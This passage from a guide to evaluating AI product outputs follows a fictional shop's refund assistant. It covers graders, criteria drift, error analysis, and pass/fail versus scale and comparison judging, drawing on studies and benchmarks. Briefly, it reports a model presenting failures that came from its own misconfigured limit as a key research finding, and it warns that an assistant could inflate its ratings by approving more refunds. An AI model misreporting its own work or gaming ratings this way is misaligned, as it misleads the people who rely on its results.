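| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Automated | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
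| | Automated | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement rose in every row, but only one of the six increases among people was statistically significant, compared with all six among the automated judges. Chance alone also produces high scores on this measure. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would score 75% on average, or about 69% if one vote in ten went to a tie. So people agreed about as often as chance would predict without context, and perhaps a little more often with it. The gain was clearer when one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other, with agreement among people between 77% and 83%.

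Context also changed which model people preferred. With no context, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the judges had the context, they still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. When the models had it too, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The ranking reversed because GPT-4o made better use of the context in its responses. The comparison between Gemma and Jamba followed the same pattern.

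By contrast, the automated judges reversed their verdicts on all three pairs when only they had the context, although one pair had been nearly tied to begin with. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that automated judges explicitly check whether a response meets each stated condition, so small differences affect their verdicts more. People were more willing to call a tie when both responses were good enough.

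The shop's graders should therefore know what information the assistant had when it replied. If only the graders can see that a customer has a trade account, they will mark the assistant down for failing to guess this, when the remedy is to connect it to the account records.

An assistant with no information about its reader still has to pitch its reply at some level. Malaviya and colleagues had an automated judge rate how well GPT-4o's responses, written without context, would suit different kinds of user. The responses scored higher for people with a basic understanding of the subject than for experts. They also scored higher for people from Western cultures, people on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. When people rated a smaller sample, their ratings correlated moderately with the automated ones for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28),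 so the income result is shaky. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may suit other readers better. A team can repeat the exercise with its own assistant and list of customers.

### How people test models on their own work

Many people who use AI already judge it informally in context, by trying a new model on a few of their own tasks and seeing how it feels, which they call vibe-testing. In a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% had done this and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judge an output, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

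The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and labelled what each tester had done. They found that testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the response. The researchers call the features of the test "input dimensions". These are the type of task, its complexity, its real-life setting, how much the request leaves unsaid and how tight its constraints are. The criteria for judging the response are "output dimensions", which include correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort of reading it and whether it can be trusted.

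A product team can easily adapt its marking criteria to different users but forget to adapt its test messages. Suppose the shop writes separate criteria for trade customers but tests the assistant on the tidy, polite messages a first-time buyer might send. Trade customers may write "4 units ret. pls advise" and attach a spreadsheet, and the tests wouldn't show how well the assistant handles such messages.

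Itzhak and colleagues then automated the practice for four invented programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Their program turned a short description of each programmer into a profile, rewrote standard coding exercises as that programmer might ask them, and had automated judges compare two models' answers from that programmer's point of view. A working solution always beat a broken one, and if both worked or both failed, the winner depended on the programmer's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model also from OpenAI.

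| Wording of the exercise | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Reworded, with nothing about the user | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

In the top row, the judges compared the same pairs of answers for all four people, and only the description of the reader changed. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B gave a long, tutorial-style explanation. Judges preferred the concise solution for the advanced developer and the longer explanation for the beginner. When the exercise itself included information about who was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the beginner's comparisons too.

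The experiment's design partly explains the size of the swing. The researchers wrote the four descriptions, including what each person likes in an answer, and the judges applied them. No actual beginners took part. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons, and on the original exercises they agreed with the automated judges 89% of the time. But the researchers had chosen short comparisons on which at least two automated judges agreed, and none compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. On the rewritten exercises, agreement was lower, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They also found much smaller shifts between two models of the same family, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. The experiment shows that a verdict can depend almost entirely on the reader a judge has in mind, but it doesn't show what a team's own beginners want.

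Some qualities are hard to judge even with a good description of the user. Google's NotebookLM can turn a person's documents into a podcast, and its team wanted to know whether the results were entertaining. Van der Maden and colleagues report that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales were adequate, and that one team member called humour "super contextual". The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed the team, titled its chapter on the subject "Humor is AGI", likening humour to artificial general intelligence.

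An average score would fail here because it would hide how differently listeners react. A joke about leaving things to the last minute might work in an episode made from lecture notes and be painful in one made from a relative's medical records. If half the listeners give the joke five and half give it one, the average is three, which describes nobody's experience. Averaging tone ratings from the shop's first-time buyers and trade customers would be the same mistake, so the shop should report the two groups separately.

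### One organisation's own standard

The user can also be an organisation. Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected work that scored 65%, or sent it back, if an employee had submitted it.

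Some of the failures were ordinary mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Other failures had more to do with context. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Another publisher might have wanted the extra detail.

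Epoch repeated the test on six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of many benchmarks, didn't do Epoch's work to its standard. A shop that wants to know which model writes better refund letters can't learn that from Epoch's results and would have to run its own test.

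### Choosing who decides

Epoch could grade the work itself because it was also the customer. The shop is judging letters that other people will read, so it has to decide who will represent those readers.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert, a "benevolent dictator", whose verdict is final. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a contract analysis tool, and in many companies it is the product manager. Husain and Shankar argue that one well-informed person gives consistent verdicts, and that a team with several judges can spend its time settling conflicts instead of improving the product. *AI Evals*, their collection of answers to students' questions, adds that a good expert knows things about users that no rubric fully captures. The expert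 can take advice from colleagues, but if a team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

Letting the complaints manager decide has some appeal, because the shop's managers could argue about the kettle drafts for weeks and this would give the team a standard by Friday. But a single judge can be consistent and wrong, just as annotators with shared guidelines can. The complaints manager also hears only from customers annoyed enough to complain, not from those who read a curt refusal and took their business elsewhere. And if she is the only person who grades, the team can't tell which of her verdicts others would share.

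Husain and Shankar suggest using several judges instead of one expert in larger organisations and for products that span complex domains or different cultures. The team then has to measure how far the judges agree. For replies in a language the team doesn't speak, *AI Evals* warns against relying on machine translation, because an accurate translation can still hide a tone that readers in that culture would find wrong. It recommends that a reviewer who knows both the language and the culture set the standard. If the shop expands to Germany, its complaints manager should therefore give up her final say over German replies. Husain and Shankar describe all this advice as opinion about what works in most cases, drawn from their experience with clients and students.

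Their suspicion of products that need five experts doesn't fully apply to the refund assistant. The job is narrow, but one reply can involve consumer law, a trade customer's accounts and a judgement about hardship, and few people know all of these well. The shop can keep most of the benefit of a single decision-maker by appointing one for each requirement. A panel is worth its extra cost where reasonable people differ and no single person knows all the customers, as with tone for buyers from several countries.

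Customers are the best judges of whether they understood a reply, but poor judges of whether the shop was right to refuse a refund. A customer can't see how the shop treated others in the same position, may not know whether a statement about her legal rights is true, and would probably rather have a mistaken refund than a correct refusal. If the shop uses customer ratings, it should compare only replies that gave the same decision. Otherwise an assistant could raise its score by approving more refunds.

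It is less clear how often experts and users would choose different outputs. The ratings that Malaviya and colleagues collected suggest that a default answer can suit a novice better than an expert, and in the vibe-testing experiment the preferred model changed completely between the beginner and the advanced developer. But both results rely on automated judges to simulate what a user would think, which is a weak substitute for asking real users. Neither experiment showed the same outputs to real experts and real users.

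The shop can easily check this itself. It could take twenty refusals that the complaints manager has passed for clarity, show them to a few recent first-time buyers and a few trade customers, and ask each reader the three questions from the clarity test. If first-time buyers misread replies that she thought were clear, she shouldn't make the final decision on clarity for that group.

### Writing it down

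Before anyone grades a reply, the team should write these choices on one page so that every grader, human or automated, judges replies for the same reader. The page should also say what the assistant should assume when it doesn't know who is writing, which is easy to forget. The fictional shop has it write for a first-time buyer, because an experienced reader loses only a few seconds to an unneeded explanation, while a novice who gets no explanation may misunderstand the decision.

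| **Refund assistant** | **First-time buyer** | **Trade customer** |
|---|---|---|
| Who is writing | A private customer who has not returned anything to the shop before | A business with an account that orders regularly |
| What they probably know | Little about the 30-day limit or how a return differs from a guarantee claim | The returns policy and terms such as "credit note" |
| Why they need the reply | To learn whether they will get their money back and what else they can do | To close or correct an entry in their accounts |
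| What a good reply does | Gives the decision and the reason in everyday words, then the next step | Gives the decision and order number first, and leaves out what they already know |
| What the assistant can see | The message, earlier messages and the order record | The same, plus the account history |
| When an employee checks first | The customer mentions illness, bereavement or money trouble | The order is above a value that the shop sets |
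| Who decides whether it is clear | Recent first-time buyers, who answer the three questions | The employee who manages trade accounts, after checking with a few customers |
| Who decides whether the tone is right | The complaints manager, after hearing the manager responsible for repeat business | The employee who manages trade accounts |
| Who decides whether legal statements are accurate | A specialist in consumer law | A specialist in commercial contracts |
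| Who decides whether the refund decision is right | A program, using the policy and the order record; the complaints manager in hardship cases | A program, using the policy and the order record |
| What is not covered yet | Replies in other languages, which go to an employee until the shop has a reviewer who knows the language and its customers | The same |
| When to revise this page | The shop gains a new kind of customer, or customers start to expect something different | The same |

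## Finding the criteria by reading real outputs

The shop's page names the person who decides whether a reply has the right tone, but it doesn't define the right tone. If the complaints manager wrote a definition before seeing another draft, she would probably put something like "polite and clear", which almost every draft would pass. Studies of people grading AI outputs suggest she would find more useful criteria by reading some drafts first.

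### The study behind "criteria drift"

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, and the user edits, deletes or adds to them. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for an automated judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those grades.

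The researchers recruited nine people who had built products on language models and gave each of them up to 40 minutes with the tool. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had processed 100 tweets. Its instructions were to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as a person or a company, describe each in one sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one switched to sentiment analysis.

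Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, although the tool was designed on the assumption that people know what they want and that their grades will reveal it. These participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first failed any output that contained anything else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

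The rule about hashtags was also less clear than it looked. One participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag such as "#justdoit", while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and wondered whether the second kind was acceptable. A second participant wanted "Nike" left out altogether, and a third wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, which looked for the # character. It matched the third participant's grades but not the second's. More grading wouldn't have fixed the mismatch, because every check EvalGen had written was based on the same interpretation of the rule.

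Shankar and colleagues coined the term criteria drift for this. Graders need criteria before they can grade, but they also need to grade to work out their criteria. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before selecting any criteria and found this useful, though their criteria kept changing afterwards. A participant who had skipped that step said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

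At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged about 3.8. The researchers thought they were low mainly because people were unsure of their own criteria. One participant twice failed an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a team looking only at those grades would not have seen that the participant's standard had changed.

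Nine people are enough to show that drift happens, even to experienced developers on a task that looks simple, but too few to show how common it is. All nine had answered a Twitter post about this problem, and they spent less than an hour on outputs from a model that is now very old. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to whatever outputs they see, much as teachers revise a marking scheme while they read more scripts, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test that.

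The study also doesn't show whether the later criteria were better. The two participants with the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. At the shop, if every draft is too long, the complaints manager may have stopped noticing by the fortieth. Whenever she changes a criterion, the team should write down why, and the reason should be about customers rather than what the assistant usually does.

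### Later tests of the idea

People have some criteria in mind before they read any outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), subject experts, lay users and language models wrote criteria for outputs about nutrition and teaching, once before seeing the outputs and once after. Each group wrote about as many criteria the second time as the first, with the experts adding slightly more. This is only weak evidence against drift, because the criteria could change while their number stays the same.

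Some of what looks like drift may be plain inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, which the participants didn't know in advance. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could easily be chance, but individual scores moved much more. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone repeated their first score. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

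The weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable between rounds. But they were scoring against eight qualities that the researchers had chosen and couldn't add their own, so the study can't rule out the kind of drift that EvalGen's users showed. It still gives the shop a reason to be careful about rewriting criteria. If the complaints manager fails a reply that she passed last week, the team should ask her what she sees now that she didn't see then. If she can't say, the criterion probably doesn't need rewriting.

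Two systems from 2026 build on the idea of criteria drift by deriving criteria from the material being judged. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores records such as essays or patient notes. A language model compares the records in pairs, and Attune turns the model's explanations into criteria that the user can inspect. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children.

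After that first inspection, the experts rarely went back to the criteria and spent most of their time on how the criteria combined into a score. Perhaps people settle on criteria sooner when their first list already reflects the material. But each expert worked for only 35 to 40 minutes, and Attune let them add or delete criteria but not reword them, which several wanted to do.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its system compares several AI attempts at the same spreadsheet task and looks for differences that no criterion covers. In an invented example, a user asks for a column of totals, and one attempt enters formulas while another pastes in the finished numbers. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right gives both attempts the same score, although the pasted totals won't update when someone changes the numbers being added.

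In a test on 259 tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. RubricCraft probably did better because it had access to the changes made in the reference solution. Comparing attempts can't explain the gain, because RubricCraft had only one attempt per task, and its rubrics did about as well before it revised them as after.

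The attempts mattered more when they came from three different families of models. AI reviewers audited 19 of the resulting revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the regressions came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made. As with the proper nouns, people who base their criteria on outputs can end up excusing whatever the outputs have in common.

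### How teams evaluate their products now

Most teams already read a lot of outputs. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) is a study of Microsoft developers based on interviews and a survey. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary of it, teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. The Microsoft researchers emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about language models, so the figures may not hold for the company as a whole.

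Van der Maden and colleagues studied how this works in organisations with fewer resources. They identified ten practices from 19 interviews held between February and May 2025.

| Practice | Interviewees who described it |
|---|---|
| Informal first checks ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad qualities into something specific | 14 |
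| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Interviewees struggled to explain exactly what they did in a vibe check, but some were quite methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud to hear whether each sounded like a real person, and scored them out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Another interviewee put criteria drift to use by keeping a list of what they liked and disliked in outputs and turning it into criteria.

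Van der Maden and colleagues think some manual checking will remain necessary, because people notice problems that no existing metric covers. Earlier researchers tended to treat it as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. The interviews make a lasting need for manual checking plausible, but they can't show that teams that rely on vibe checks build better products, because interviewees only described their own work.

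The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 described, was knowing what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Feedback can be genuine but too vague to act on. One team gave its chatbot to a tester who found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. They believed her but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length or the order of the conversation. Even a precise result can leave the cause unclear. A product that scores 4.6 out of ten may have a bad prompt, a bad search step or an unsuitable model, or its parts may work separately but fail together.

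Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies, based on what the more successful teams did. First, a team can write down in advance how each part of the product is most likely to fail, how anyone would notice and what the team could change. Second, it can keep a shared log of observations. Third, it can change one thing at a time and record the effect. Nobody has tested whether these remedies close the gap, but the first two have a lot in common with a method that many practitioners recommend for finding criteria.

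### Error analysis, step by step

That method is error analysis, in which a team reads what its product has done, describes the failures and sorts them into types. Its main steps come from qualitative research. *AI Evals* describes the method in roughly this order.

1. **Sample traces.** A trace is the full record of one interaction, including the messages, any tools the assistant used and the final result. The shop would choose refund requests from both first-time buyers and trade customers, about working and faulty goods. Some should be random, because a team that searches only for known problems will find only those. Before launch, a model can invent requests, but these can't show how common a failure will be.
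2. **Write free notes.** The person who decides on quality reads each trace and writes down whatever seems wrong from the customer's side, without a checklist. It is usually enough to note the first failure, since later ones often follow from it. The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link that the assistant had no way to look up. Working out causes can wait.
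3. **Group the notes.** "Doesn't say what she can do now", "just says sorry" and "dead end" might all become one failure type, called "no next step".
4. **Count.** The counts help the team decide what to fix first, though it should weigh severity too. One false promise of a refund matters more than several stiff greetings.
5. **Stop when new traces teach nothing.** Researchers call this point theoretical saturation. It comes when further reading neither reveals a new type of failure nor changes an existing one.

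The team can then fix the easy problems straight away, often by adding a line to the prompt. Husain and Shankar suggest building an automated evaluator mainly for failures that persist after these fixes. In their own projects, they have spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, most of it on understanding failures.

They also recommend how much to read:

| Occasion | Amount |
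|---|---|
| First reading, without suggestions from an AI | At least 30 traces |
| First full review | About 100 varied traces, or more if the team is still learning |
| After any significant change | 20 to 50 outputs, in about half an hour |
| Each later full review, typically every two to four weeks | 100 or more new traces |
| Between reviews | 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones |

These numbers come from practitioners' advice, not an experiment. If a failure affects 3% of replies, 30 randomly chosen traces have a 40% chance of missing it, and 100 traces have about a 5% chance. If it affects 1% of replies, even 100 traces will miss it more than a third of the time. So a team can reach saturation without seeing rare, serious failures, and it needs rule checks or a deliberate search to catch them. If the team picks traces for variety, its counts won't show how often each failure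 happens to real customers.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading the first 30 traces without AI help, because an AI's early guesses can bias the reader. After that, an AI can look for similar failures in the remaining traces, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. Automated ratings can also help an expert see what a criterion means in practice. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that showed experts its chatbot's outputs next to an automated judge's scores and asked them whether the criteria captured anything meaningful. The experts disagreed with some of the judge's scores.

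### Whether to define success first

Practitioners disagree about how much of this reading should come before the first evaluation. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Eugene Yan recommends eval-driven development, where a team defines success through evaluations before it builds a feature. Anthropic recommends it too. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing the evaluations settles which of them is right. Anthropic also warns that a team that waits too long has to work out its criteria from a live system, which makes it easier to mistake what the system does for what it should do.

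Husain and Shankar advise against eval-driven development in most cases. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that writes evaluators first will spend time on failures that never happen. They also advise against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers checking each item tend to overlook everything else. In their example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, exactly as the policy says. Nobody realises how frustrating this is for the customer until they read a few of the conversations.

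The two sides recommend much of the same work. Yan's process begins with looking at data and labelling failures. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and advises teams to read transcripts and revise any evaluation that proves unfair. Husain and Shankar accept early evaluators for rules that a team is sure about, such as never mentioning a competitor.

People still disagree about how much a team should write before it has any outputs to read. Nobody seems to have settled this by giving two teams the same product and having them work in opposite orders. The experience of EvalGen's participants supports reading first, but one of Attune's tests supports writing first. When Chopra and colleagues used Attune to score the severity of patients' injuries, it matched the clinicians' scores 60% of the time with no guidance, 63% with a few scored examples and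 86% with existing written guidelines. The clinicians' scores may well have reflected the same guidelines, which would make the gain look larger. Still, a team in a field that has already worked out its criteria would be foolish not to start from them.

The shop can write its three rule checks on the first day, because the team doesn't need to read a hundred replies to know that a refund must match the price paid. For requirements that depend on judgement, it can write one rough sentence and then start reading replies. The sentence will probably be wrong, but the team can look back at it if its standards begin to slip.

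### One criterion in three versions

For refusals, the fictional shop's rough sentence is "The reply is helpful when refusing." The table shows how two rounds of reading change it.

| Version | Criterion | Replies that forced a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply is helpful when refusing | An accurate, friendly refusal that apologises twice and wishes the customer a lovely week |
| 2 | The reply offers a refused customer an alternative | One reply that offers 10% off another kettle, and one that explains the manufacturer's guarantee |
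| 3 | The reply tells a refused customer what they can still do | None so far |

The two managers disagree about the friendly refusal. One passes it because it is kind and correct, while the other fails it because it doesn't tell the customer what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of "helpful", so the team asks what the second manager found lacking in the reply and writes the answer into version 2.

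Both managers agree that version 2 then gives the wrong verdict on two replies. The discount passes because it is an alternative, but the customer wanted to get rid of a kettle and has no use for another. One grader fails the reply about the guarantee because the guarantee comes from the manufacturer, so the shop has offered nothing. Yet the customer would be glad to know about it if the kettle broke next month.

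Version 3 no longer requires the shop to offer something. The team adds a short note on how to apply it. The option must concern the item the customer wrote about and be available to her under the policy and the order record. An invitation to write back with questions doesn't count. If she has no options left, the reply should say so plainly.

Two support agents grading the same refusal separately would now probably reach the same verdict, which was unlikely with "helpful". The short kettle draft, which the complaints manager preferred, fails version 3 because it only invites questions. She can fix that by adding one sentence about the guarantee and still have the shorter letter. The team also has to regrade the refusals it has already read, because some may have passed version 1 for being polite.

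## Choosing between pass/fail, scales, checklists and comparisons

The short kettle draft fails the shop's latest criterion, but that doesn't determine which of the two original drafts is better. The answer depends on how the team asks for a judgement. The table uses invented figures to show the shop's two managers judging both drafts in four ways.

| Form of judgement | What the managers answer | Short draft | Long draft | Winner |
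|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Does the reply tell her what she can still do? | Fail | Pass | Long |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | How good is the reply overall? | 4.0 on average | 3.5 on average | Short |
| Weighted checklist | Which of four criteria does the reply meet? | 7 points out of 10 | 8 points out of 10 | Long |
| Comparison | Which reply would you rather send? | One vote | One vote | Neither |

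The managers agree on the pass/fail verdicts because the only question is whether a draft mentions the guarantee, and only the long one does. When they rate the drafts, the complaints manager gives the short one 5 and the long one 3, while the manager responsible for repeat business gives them 3 and 4. The short draft has the higher average only because the complaints manager's ratings are further apart. She may feel more strongly, or she may just use more of the scale. A comparison records only which draft each manager prefers, so the result is a tie. The long draft wins on the checklist because it gets three points for telling the customer what she can still do.

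### Pass/fail or a scale

A pass/fail verdict records whether a reply reaches a threshold, but not by how much. The short draft is one sentence away from passing, yet it gets the same verdict as a reply that only says "No". A team also has to define the threshold before anyone grades, because asking whether a reply is "helpful, yes or no" is as vague as asking for a rating out of five. The shop's criterion works because the team has written down which options count.

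Husain and Shankar, writing as practitioners, recommend pass/fail grading in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). They say that graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle value to avoid a hard decision. A pass/fail choice forces them to decide and takes less time. To track gradual progress, they suggest using several pass/fail checks, such as one for each of five facts a reply should contain. Eugene Yan also has his automated judges return pass or fail where possible. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, he explains that a team can then count how many bad outputs the judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects.

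Husain and Shankar also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. That is true only if the ratings are very inconsistent. If a new prompt improves twenty replies from 3 to 4, and the pass mark is 3, the average rating rises by a full point while the pass rate stays the same.

The experimental evidence is thin. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a tool for grading with rubrics and tests it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. An automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on the one pass/fail criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. This is weak evidence for pass/fail, because a judge that guesses will be right more often with two options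 than with five, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against using these results to rank the types of criterion.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human and AI ratings agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. This is a reason to prefer a short scale when an AI does the grading, but the experiment didn't include pass/fail. They also cite earlier research in which people judged language outputs more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or two-point ones, which counts against the practitioners' advice.

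The case for pass/fail rests mostly on experience. It is still a sensible default for a small team, because defining a pass mark makes people say what they will accept. A scale is better when the degree matters and the team can describe each point. For tone, the shop could define a 3 as "I would send this unchanged", a 2 as "I would edit a sentence first" and a 1 as "I would rewrite it". With these definitions, two managers would be answering the same question, though they can still disagree about whether a reply needs editing.

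### Choosing the better of two

People who struggle to say how good a reply is can often say which of two they prefer. A comparison records that preference, including the influence of qualities nobody has written down. It doesn't show why one reply won or whether either is good enough.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparisons against rubric scoring with 51 practising lawyers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks, instructing it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Lawyers scored one answer of each quality with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared the answers in pairs on others. The rank correlation with the intended quality order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

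The gap is smaller than it looks, because with only three levels to put in order, swapping two neighbours cuts a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. In individual judgements, lawyers favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics, where chance would give 50%. The better answers also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. If that held for all the comparisons, lawyers would favour the better answer about 56% of the time without the help of length. Length may be a real merit in a legal memo, since covering more exceptions takes more words. But the shop's managers disagree about whether length is a merit in their letters, and judges who favour longer ones could decide the question without anyone noticing.

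Comparisons by automated judges have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. When it directly compared 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better, it picked that response 78.5% of the time. But forcing a choice can also produce a winner when there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller OpenAI models gave competing responses almost the same average scores, and their choice of winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, swayed AI judges more in comparisons than in separate scoring.

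An easy precaution against order bias is to have the AI judge compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts differ, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) does. Human judges should also be able to call a tie.

Even many comparisons can't show that the winner is acceptable. If two refusals both leave out the guarantee, the managers can still choose the politer one, even though it fails the criterion. Similarly, Hong found that Epoch AI's two top-ranked models were below its employee standard.

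One option is to compare each output with a professional's work. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. The tasks took an average of seven hours to complete. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human work, spending over an hour on each comparison. The researchers chose comparisons partly because experts consider style and appearance as well as correctness, and partly because a team can always make the test harder by comparing outputs with stronger work. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work.

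That figure is now old, and newer ones aren't directly comparable. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA. Claude Fable 5 took first place on it in June 2026 with a score of 1932, which isn't a win rate against professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) turns the same kind of comparison into a pass mark. AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects and pass when their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent passed 2.5% of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the agents are compared with a person's finished work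 and not with the latest rival model, a rise like this means that they have improved. But the pass mark was so high that the first score didn't separate near misses from hopeless attempts, which together made up the other 97.5%.

### Adding up a checklist

A weighted checklist breaks quality into separate criteria, gives each a number of points and adds up the points a reply earns. The usual formula, which Autorubric also uses, is:

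score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A negative weight is a penalty. The shop's first checklist has no penalties:

| Criterion | Weight | Short draft | Long draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct decision and the correct reason | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells a refused customer what she can still do | 3 | 0 | 3 |
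| Opens with the decision or the reason for it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't attribute a complaint to her that she didn't make | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 |

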